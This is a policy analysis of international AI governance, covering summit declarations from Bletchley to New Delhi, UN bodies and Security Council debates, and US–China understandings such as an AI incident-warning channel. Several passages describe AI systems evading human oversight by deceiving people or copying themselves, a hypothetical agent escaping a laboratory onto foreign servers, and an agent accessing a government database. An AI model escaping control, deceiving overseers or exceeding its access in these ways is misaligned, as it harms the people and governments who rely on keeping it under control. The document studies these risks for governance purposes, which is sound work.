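The Bletchley list is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Paris count comes from Canada's copy of the statement by the AI Action Summit (2025). The Law Gazette put the Paris count at 60 national governments, apparently because it included the EU and the African Union. An Indian embassy's copy of the New Delhi declaration by the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries. Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

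Far more governments attended the later summits, so the rise from 28 countries to 89 does not show that broad texts attract more members. A fairer comparison follows the 28 countries that were at Bletchley. Of these, 25 joined the ministerial statement in Seoul, 22 signed in Paris and 26 endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Their participation fell when the agenda widened in Paris, then recovered almost to the Bletchley level in New Delhi for an equally broad text.

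### Bletchley and Seoul

Governments at the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain, agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or problems controlling them. They worried most about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The United States, China and India all signed the declaration, which seems to support the case for focusing on catastrophic risks.

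The Bletchley declaration also covered issues other than catastrophic risks. Its signatories affirmed that governments need to address human rights, fairness, bias and privacy, and called all of these issues critically important. They committed to very little beyond studying the risks together and developing domestic policies, which could differ from country to country. Bletchley therefore shows that rivals could describe a shared danger in a broad and undemanding text, but not that they would accept a narrow rule.

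The Seoul summit produced two main texts. According to the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders' group consisted of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK, the United States and the EU. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) notes that a larger group of ministers agreed on a separate statement the next day.

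The ministers were more specific about catastrophic risk than the governments at any of the other summits. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they named two abilities that could pose severe risks:

- helping non-state actors to make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons;
- evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or by copying itself without permission.

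They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds.

China attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives no reason, but notes that Chinese officials took part in the safety discussions. A day earlier, 16 AI companies, at least one of them Chinese, had made voluntary safety commitments. China may have disliked the statement's reference to human rights law, or thresholds drawn up largely by American allies. It may also have been unwilling to go further than it had at Bletchley.

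China is not among the states that accepted the most detailed text on catastrophic risk. This is awkward for supporters of a catastrophe-only agreement, because China is one of the two leading AI powers. But a state's absence is weak evidence that it objects to the content. Ireland is also absent, and that doesn't mean it opposes limits on biological weapons.

### Why two governments refused to sign in Paris

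France gave the next summit a much wider agenda. The signatories in Paris set priorities including narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and protecting jobs. They also called for reflection on gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, they praised the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments from Seoul.

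The United States and Britain, which had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, stayed out. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had also joined both earlier texts, are missing from the list. These absences are the best evidence in the record that a wider scope drives states away, but the American and British governments' reasons for staying out complicate that evidence.

Britain explained its position in a minister's letter, *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham* (Twycross, 2025). The government agreed with much of the text but felt that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address the "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit, so it was willing to discuss subjects other than security.

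Britain's objections give some support to a narrow scope, since a text devoted to catastrophic risks would presumably have said more about national security. But Britain also wanted the text to be clearer about how countries would govern AI together, which would probably have made the commitment more demanding. It did not complain that the statement limited its sovereignty too much.

The United States gave no official reason. In a speech at the summit, Vice President JD Vance opposed an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also warned countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states, comparing it, according to DW, to "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". President Macron replied in his closing speech that he too favoured cutting red tape, but that people would not trust AI without regulation.

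Washington could have refused for any of several reasons. The statement mentioned gender equality and human rights, subjects on which the new administration disagreed with many of the signatories. China had signed it. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to set up a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. In addition, the summit took place only three weeks after President Trump took office, so his officials had little time to influence the draft.

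### New Delhi: a broad text that asked for nothing

The New Delhi summit a year later produced another broad, non-binding text. Its seven themes were access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills and energy efficiency. This time the United States, under the same government, endorsed the text, as did Britain, China, Russia and Iran.

The United States had not softened its position on governance. On 20 February Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The declaration came out late the next day, and the United States was among those that backed it, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports.

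Kratsios could support the text without contradicting himself because it required nothing of the United States. The word "voluntary" appears in it ten times. Its signatories promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and recognised the importance of voluntary measures led by industry. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that this wording matched the administration's preferences.

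The United States refused the Paris text but endorsed the New Delhi one. Both covered many subjects, so the number of subjects cannot explain the difference. Unlike the Paris text, the New Delhi text did not mention the UN panel and dialogue, market concentration, human rights or gender equality. Washington may have objected to the UN's role, to particular subjects, or to both.

If particular subjects were the problem, negotiators could win over the United States by leaving out the few it finds offensive, without limiting the agreement to catastrophic risks. The New Delhi text has almost nothing on catastrophic risk. On safety, it mostly describes shared tools and says that a better understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important.

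Britain's change of position is harder to explain. Its stated objection to the Paris text applies at least as strongly to the New Delhi text, which is vaguer about governance and has just as little on national security. Britain may have preferred not to sign without the United States in 2025, although ministers gave a different reason.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, neither of which can make rules for states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and others. The panel has 40 members, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*.

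UN members endorsed the plan unanimously, according to Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that the Dialogue held an opening session in New York that September, where delegates discussed the social, economic and scientific effects of AI but not its military uses.

The United States did not block the panel's creation, but in February 2026 it voted against the proposed members. The General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, and only Paraguay sided with the United States. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. About a week later, the United States and Paraguay both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

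These two decisions came close together, and neither involved a binding rule. The panel can only write reports, so it places almost no direct limit on states' sovereignty. The vote suggests that Washington objects to the UN as a forum even when the UN has no authority. Washington may also fear what the panel could become, which is the same worry R has in the example of an agreement that might later add an ethics clause.

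The General Assembly asked the chairs of the Dialogue's first full session, planned for Geneva in July 2026, to summarise the discussion. It did not ask governments to adopt a text there, so states had no commitment to accept or refuse.

### The Security Council turns to frontier AI

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, chaired by Britain. China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). The United States called the second meeting, in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

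The American position had changed by the debate of 24 September 2025. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that the American speaker rejected centralised control and described social equity, "climate catastrophism" and "so-called 'existential risks'" as ideological fixations that endanger progress.

This remark is a problem for the argument. A catastrophe-only agreement would drop social equity and climate but keep the risk of extinction, which this government apparently put in the same category. So leaving out ethics would not leave a subject that everyone accepts. The objection seems to apply more to loss of control than to misuse, since Trump had spoken the day before about enforcing the ban on biological weapons.

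At the same debate, Yoshua Bengio told the Council that countries that distrust one another need agreements they can verify, and that this requires new technology. He also mentioned that more than 200 people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, had just called for international "red lines" against unacceptable AI risks, according to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Only four of the Council's 15 members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) supported a joint statement on AI that December, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

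The meeting of 23 September 2026 came closer to testing a narrow scope. France called it to discuss misuse and loss of control, and argued that the Council should be involved because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Recent events had made the danger more concrete. The UN's scientific panel had just published an account of the attack on Hugging Face, and that day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

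The narrower agenda did not change the American position. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that international oversight of AI was a "globalist scheme". *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had earlier called the existential threat a "hoax". At the Council, Kratsios rejected both a pause and any new governance structure, and offered instead to share the benefits of American technology with allies and partners.

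The other permanent members disagreed with the United States, but also with one another:

- **France** wanted governments to write common rules within the UN, strengthen monitoring and set up a global mechanism. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the task to regulating atomic energy.
- **Britain** wanted a single set of global standards. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said that AI would be central to its leadership of the G20 in 2027, ABC News reported.
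- **Russia** wanted people to keep control of AI, but thought that each state should decide on the controls. It wanted international dialogue to be inclusive, based on consensus and limited to governments.
- **China** wanted countries to give development and security equal weight and to be free to choose their technology. Ambassador Fu Cong criticised countries that form exclusive technology blocs, and called for more open-source models.

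The Russian position and the French call for a global mechanism come from a Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*.

Russia's answer also weakens the case for narrow scope, because it shows that a state can agree about a danger without agreeing to give anyone else a say in how to manage it. Its delegate agreed that the main subject, human control of AI, was important, but still wanted to leave the controls to national governments.

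### Subject, forum and binding limits

Governments can object to what an agreement covers, where they would negotiate it or whether it binds them. A narrow scope deals only with the first objection. The table separates these objections, based on the positions each government has taken in these texts and meetings.

| | Subject matter | Forum | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Objects to "cultural agendas" and to talk of existential risks | Rejects governance by international bodies and fears Chinese influence in them | Opposes a pause and "burdensome regulations" |
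| China | Wants development treated as equal to security | Wants inclusive talks and opposes exclusive blocs | Did not join a call for binding measures in 2026 |
| Russia | Accepts human control as a subject | Wants talks between governments, by consensus | Wants each state to set its own controls |
| India | Put access and growth first in New Delhi | Has signed at every summit and hosted one | Hosted a text that was voluntary throughout |
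| United Kingdom | Wanted more on national security in Paris | Plans to use the G20 | Wants common global standards |
| France | Has promoted both broad and narrow agendas | Prefers the UN | Wants common rules and monitoring |
| Developing countries | Mainly want access and less concentration of power | Often want every country to have a say | Several want an international framework |

The American entries draw partly on the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* quotes the plan's complaints about cultural agendas and Chinese influence in international AI efforts, and describes an alternative strategy of spreading American technology so that American standards spread with it. A catastrophe-only agreement would address the complaint about cultural agendas but not the one about Chinese influence, and it might increase that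 influence because it needs China as a member.

India's entry for binding limits is inferred from the New Delhi Declaration, issued at the summit it hosted. A host has to find wording that its guests will accept, so India might support stronger rules than the declaration contains. India has signed both texts that emphasised frontier risk and texts that barely mentioned it, which suggests that scope has not been decisive for India either.

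Developing countries have taken different positions. At the Council in September 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister called for a global framework to limit the harm from concentrating power in a few countries and companies. Panama also wanted an international regulatory framework, while Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria said that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its data storage and processing capacity. A year later, Liberia's ambassador urged the Council not to let hesitation lead to catastrophe, so rich countries are not alone in worrying about frontier risk.

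These governments have less reason than the United States to welcome a narrow scope. An agreement limited to catastrophic risks would leave out access to technology, which many of them care about most, unless negotiators added it as a side benefit. African participation grew as the summits paid more attention to access, from three countries at Bletchley and Seoul to seven in Paris and 12 in New Delhi, though wider invitations probably explain part of the increase. Even in New Delhi, fewer than a quarter of Africa's 54 UN members endorsed the text.

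### Did scope decide the outcome?

The agenda widened between Bletchley and Paris, and two important governments declined to sign in Paris, which suggests that scope mattered. But the United States also changed presidents between the two summits. Joe Biden's government had signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and in March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which covered human rights and sustainable development, so it accepted both broad texts and the UN as a forum. The American refusal in Paris could therefore reflect the election rather than the agenda.

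Looking only at Trump's second term avoids this problem. The next table sorts the American decisions by the scope of the text or meeting and by whether an international body had a role.

| | No role for an international body | Some role for an international body |
|---|---|---|
| Many subjects | New Delhi Declaration: endorsed | Paris statement: refused; UN panel's members: voted against |
| Catastrophic risks only | None of these meetings offered such a text | Security Council, September 2026: rejected any new structure |

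When a text covered many subjects, the American response depended on whether an international body was involved. If one was, the United States rejected both broad and narrow agendas. The main exception is the General Assembly resolution of August 2025 that created the panel, which the United States did not vote against.

This pattern fits an objection to delegation or to the UN better than an objection to breadth. It cannot show whether delegation or the UN matters more, because the bodies in question were all part of the UN or closely tied to it. It also rests on a handful of decisions by a single government. Other differences between the texts, such as the Paris text's references to gender equality, could explain some of those decisions.

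Because the texts were also all non-binding, a government could endorse one to please its host, or refuse one to please voters at home, without expecting either choice to affect its policies. Kratsios's two positions in New Delhi show how little an endorsement can mean. Governments would examine each clause of a binding treaty more carefully, so breadth might matter much more than it did at the summits.

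### The text that nobody has offered

Supporters of a catastrophe-only agreement can reply that none of the summits or UN meetings described here put a binding text of that kind to a vote, so no government has voted against Amodei's first step, a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Bletchley and Seoul both covered rights and inclusion as well, and the Security Council meeting of September 2026 was a briefing. Kratsios rejected a pause and a new structure, but a simple ban would need neither.

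The reply is fair, but it shows only that the prediction remains untested. The reply is also stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because limits on frontier training would require someone to check compliance. American statements since 2025 give little reason to expect the United States to support an international body that does this. Direct talks between Trump and Xi avoid the problem of a UN forum, but they involve only two states.

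Shortly before the General Assembly's session in September 2026, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI. This was the closest thing to a request for binding rules. Roytburg reports that neither the United States nor China supported it. Their lack of support is weak evidence against a narrow treaty, because the leaders issued a general appeal rather than a draft, but it shows that concentrating on safety was not enough to bring in either of the two states that matter most.

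A better test would offer governments three versions of the same agreement. The first would ban the use of AI to make biological weapons and create no new organisation. The second would add an international body to test models, and the third would replace that body with clauses on discrimination and content. If many governments accepted the first version and refused the third, scope would clearly affect acceptance. If they also refused the second, supporters would have to explain how a narrow agreement could work without anyone to check compliance.

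Britain's plans for the G20 could help show why Washington rejected a new structure at the UN. The group includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and it has no permanent secretariat. If Washington accepted common safety standards there, that would suggest it objects mainly to the forum. If it refused them even without a new body to enforce them, it would more likely be objecting to international limits of any kind.

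## The US–China channel: narrow commitments between two rivals

The direct talks between Trump's government and China are the closest there has been to a test of how his government would respond to a text that covered only severe AI risks and gave no role to an international body. The summits and UN meetings provided no such test. On 22 September 2026, Trump rejected a "globalist scheme" for overseeing AI. Three days later, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

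The US and Chinese governments have reached three understandings on AI since 2024, none of which is a treaty. Each time, they gave separate accounts that do not fully match.

| Meeting | In both governments' written accounts | From one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | US: the two countries had never said this before |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for AI incidents | US: both sides will call AI "super intelligence". China: Trump favours stronger cooperation on AI |
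| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No specific commitment on AI | US, in spoken remarks: "joint guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions. China, in writing: Xi's call to guard against safety risks |

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and agreed that military AI requires prudence. Dawn reported that China's official summary included the point about nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

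The commitment required little of either government. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) notes that it did not arise from fear that one of them was about to give AI control of its weapons. A month earlier, Biden had forbidden American officials to use AI to bypass nuclear launch procedures. China moved further, at least diplomatically. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that China had resisted nuclear arms talks for months and avoided a public declaration on AI.

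The sentence covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. Suppose an AI system that analyses satellite data wrongly detects 200 incoming missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. A person would still decide whether to launch, as the two leaders promised, but could launch because of the AI's error.

Two months before Lima, China declined to sign a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" at a summit on military AI in Seoul. The blueprint covered military AI in general. Its supporters also wanted human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to Fortune (2024). China's acceptance of the shorter Lima sentence somewhat supports the argument for narrow scope. But the wording, the forum and the number of governments all differed, so nobody can tell which difference mattered to Beijing.

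### The September dialogue and the incident channel

The Biden administration held talks on AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. The Trump administration resumed them in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry described this as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations. Roytburg reports that Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

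Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes at length from the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting, which gives a different impression of both men. It said that Xi proposed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and that Trump wanted to strengthen cooperation because AI concerns the future of humanity. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

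The written results are much closer to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts. Both announce a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and China expected it "in November 2026". The White House also reported an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred name for all AI, but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

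Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Almost two months later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

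In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These were American expectations rather than agreed terms, and they included no promise to slow AI development.

The dialogue has therefore met at least once, in New York in September. The November round is harder to confirm. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that month, but as of early December neither government appears to have announced a separate dialogue session.

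### What each side reported from Shenzhen

The two presidents met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that the two men discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant.

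The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions. The action plan both sides agreed to draw up concerns their relationship as a whole.

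The more specific claim came from Bessent, who told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as describing the agreement in two ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

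Under the broader version, a person would have to take part each time a ship's AI-guided gun fired at an incoming missile, which might leave too little time to defend the ship. Under the narrower one, a general could approve an invasion and let AI choose every target. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" the leaders promised in Lima. An officer who approves 300 AI-selected targets in an hour is involved in each strike, but has an average of 12 seconds to consider each one.

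The claim of a military agreement rests on Bessent's interview, and the official Chinese account does not confirm it. China may have accepted the agreement privately, or Bessent may have made a general remark by Xi sound more precise than it was. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. For now, the claim is best treated as an American report of a conversation.

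### Why a warning channel has a low sovereignty cost

The incident channel delegates no authority to an outside body. Neither country has to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres or limit what its companies or armed forces develop. Each side also decides what to report, so a government can stay silent about an incident without clearly breaking a promise. On Abbott and Snidal's scale, the channel therefore requires giving up less sovereignty than even a simple rule.

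Sending an alert can still harm the country that sends it, because the alert may reveal what the country's best models can do, how its laboratories failed, or which software flaw an escaped agent used. Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and could do 100 units of damage to the United States. Telling China would lower the chance of that damage from 50% to 20%, because Chinese engineers could shut down the copies running on their servers. The alert would therefore reduce the expected damage by 30 units. If revealing the information would do 20 units of harm, the government should send the alert.

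If engineers instead catch the agent before it leaves the laboratory, sharing the lesson with China might lower the chance of a later American disaster from 5% to 3%, a benefit of only 2. The harm from disclosure would still be 20, so the government would keep quiet. Governments will therefore tend to use a voluntary channel to report accidents that have already spread, but few of the near misses that could help others prevent one. The same calculation applies to discoveries such as December's cryptographic weaknesses.

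Earlier agreements show how governments can create a stronger duty without sending inspectors. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. In 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments agreed on a convention requiring members to report civil nuclear accidents that could release significant radiation across a border. The convention makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, but the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them.

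These agreements define which events matter, which the AI channel does not yet do. The nuclear convention also has an advantage that an AI version would lack, because other countries can often detect radiation themselves. Swedish instruments detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. An AI agent that copied itself onto foreign servers might leave no sign that anyone recognised.

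### What a warning can do about loss of control

First, an alert could prevent a mistaken response. If an agent from an American company broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government. The US could quickly explain that the break-in was an accident and share the addresses and passwords the agent was using. Sharing them would help China stop the agent and make the explanation more believable, since a government conducting a real attack would be reluctant to help defeat it.

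Speed is a serious problem, however. The attack on Hugging Face unfolded within hours, and California did not require OpenAI to report it. A government cannot warn anyone about an incident it has not heard of, so the channel would work better if each country first required its companies to quickly report escapes to the government.

A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers, and it is least reliable when relations are at their worst. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two countries' defence chiefs, and China declined. The two governments agreed at the September summit to accelerate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but either side could still leave a call unanswered.

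Above all, the channel does not stop anyone from building a system that people cannot control. It cannot reveal a secret training run, and a warning may be useless if the system has already spread too widely to shut down. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing could help earlier, because a method that exposes deception in American models might also work on Chinese ones. But each government might worry that its rival would learn from a good test for dangerous abilities how to develop them.

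### Military uses of the same models

The Lima sentence and Bessent's account of Shenzhen are both about armed forces, a subject many AI rules leave out. A frontier model that finds software flaws for a bank to repair can find the same flaws for a military hacking unit. A model that summarises company documents can also summarise intercepted messages, and one that schedules deliveries can help plan a campaign.

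Armed forces already use AI extensively. The South China Morning Post reports that the American military used it more in the war with Iran than in any previous conflict. Palantir's Maven Smart System combined data from many sources and recommended operations. American forces also used AI in their campaign against Venezuela, according to CNAS (2026), while China's military has large ambitions for AI but has not tested them in war.

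The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. A company that sells a dual-use system to both hospitals and armies still has to comply. The exemption is based on the EU's treaties, which leave national security to each member state.

The UN General Assembly likewise confined its Global Dialogue and scientific panel to the non-military domain. Diplomats discuss autonomous weapons and other military AI in separate forums. This division helped governments agree on the Dialogue, but it means delegates there cannot examine an army's loss of control over a model, even though they can examine a company's loss of control over the same model.

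Such exclusions matter much more for loss of control than for non-state misuse. An army could connect a model to weapons, give it access to secret networks and tell it to resist enemy attempts to switch it off. If the model then pursued the wrong goal, it might be harder to stop than a civilian system.

Including military use has the opposite problem. To check that a person approved each strike, inspectors would need access to command records and weapon software, which could show a rival how the military fights. This is the high sovereignty cost that Abbott and Snidal associate with national security. The two governments' understandings cover military use only because nobody checks compliance.

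Negotiators could reduce the conflict by writing rules for how models are trained rather than for their users. If a company had to test every frontier model for signs of deception before releasing it to any customer, an army that bought the model would benefit from the tests without opening its own operations to outsiders. But the rule would lose much of its value if defence ministries trained their own models, or retrained civilian ones in secret. CNAS more modestly recommends that experts from the two countries work out what human control of nuclear decisions means in practice and start talks about conventional weapons. It argues that such exchanges could help each side tell accidents from intended attacks.

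### Have great powers ever given up a powerful weapon?

Some scholars doubt that the United States and China will ever go much further. They argue that the major powers have no clear record of restricting a powerful military technology without having a substitute for it. The table shows whether five well-known agreements fit this claim.

| Restriction | What the powers could still use | What happened later |
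|---|---|---|
| Limits on battleships, 1922 | Cruisers and submarines | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Ban on biological weapons, 1972 | Nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union cheated |
| Limits on missile defences, 1972 | The threat of retaliation, but no other way to stop missiles in flight | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Ban on ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, 1987 | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft | The two sides destroyed almost 2,700 missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
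| Ban on chemical weapons, 1993 | Precise conventional weapons and nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia reported destroying their declared stocks |

Four of the five agreements fit the claim. The 1963 test ban fits it too, since the powers could continue testing underground.

Missile defence is the best counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to protect no more than two sites each, later one, which left most of their cities open to attack for three decades. Defenders of the claim can answer, largely correctly, that neither side gave up much, because the defences of 1972 worked badly and an enemy could overwhelm them by building more missiles. But both governments also feared that better defences would lead to a larger arms race and leave them no safer, which is close to the argument for limiting frontier AI.

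The claim is also hard to disprove, because almost every weapon has some substitute, and a critic can always say that a technology states gave up was not powerful enough to count. A more useful question is what substitute a particular AI agreement would leave. Under the Lima sentence, human commanders keep doing a job they already do. Under a limit on much more capable future systems, armies could still use today's models, which might satisfy them if they trusted their rival to do the same. But today's models might be a poor substitute for what a rival built by secretly breaking the limit. The historical record is therefore a stronger objection to deep limits on training than to a warning channel, which takes no weapon away.

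### Sceptical and hopeful readings

Sceptics see the channel as a small exception to a policy of competition. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent described the American lead in AI as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

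Before the September summit, some Chinese commentators argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would keep tightening its controls (Asia Times, 2026). The two governments have also used the same words to mean different things. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) found this in their accounts of the May 2026 summit and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Ambiguity helps leaders announce an agreement, but it would be dangerous in an emergency if the two sides had different ideas of what counts as a serious incident.

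Another weakness is that the AI dialogue began within the trade consultations, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it. The link to trade could also help if either side wanted to offer a trade concession in return for one on AI, although the dispute over chips would make such a bargain difficult.

The hopeful reading is that both governments at least accepted something. A Chinese official called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), and Fudan University (2026) considers the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Analysts cited by CBS News saw no breakthrough in September but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. Officials who meet regularly can also learn whom to call, and may find subjects on which both sides would want a firmer promise.

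Optimists can point to 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June and signed the nuclear test ban treaty in August. This shows that rivals can set up a modest channel without giving up on a more demanding agreement. It does not prove that the hotline led to the treaty, since the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments reason to want both.

The channel also supports part of the argument for narrow scope, because a government that rejected any new global structure for AI agreed to discuss the risks directly with its main rival. But the dialogue also covers benefits, so it isn't strictly limited to catastrophe. The lack of inspectors or limits explains the agreement to talk at least as well as the subject does.

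Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could name the offices that will send and receive alerts and ask them to practise with an invented incident, such as an agent escaping from a laboratory. An exercise would require no inspections and reveal few secrets, but officials would have to decide together when an incident is serious enough to report.
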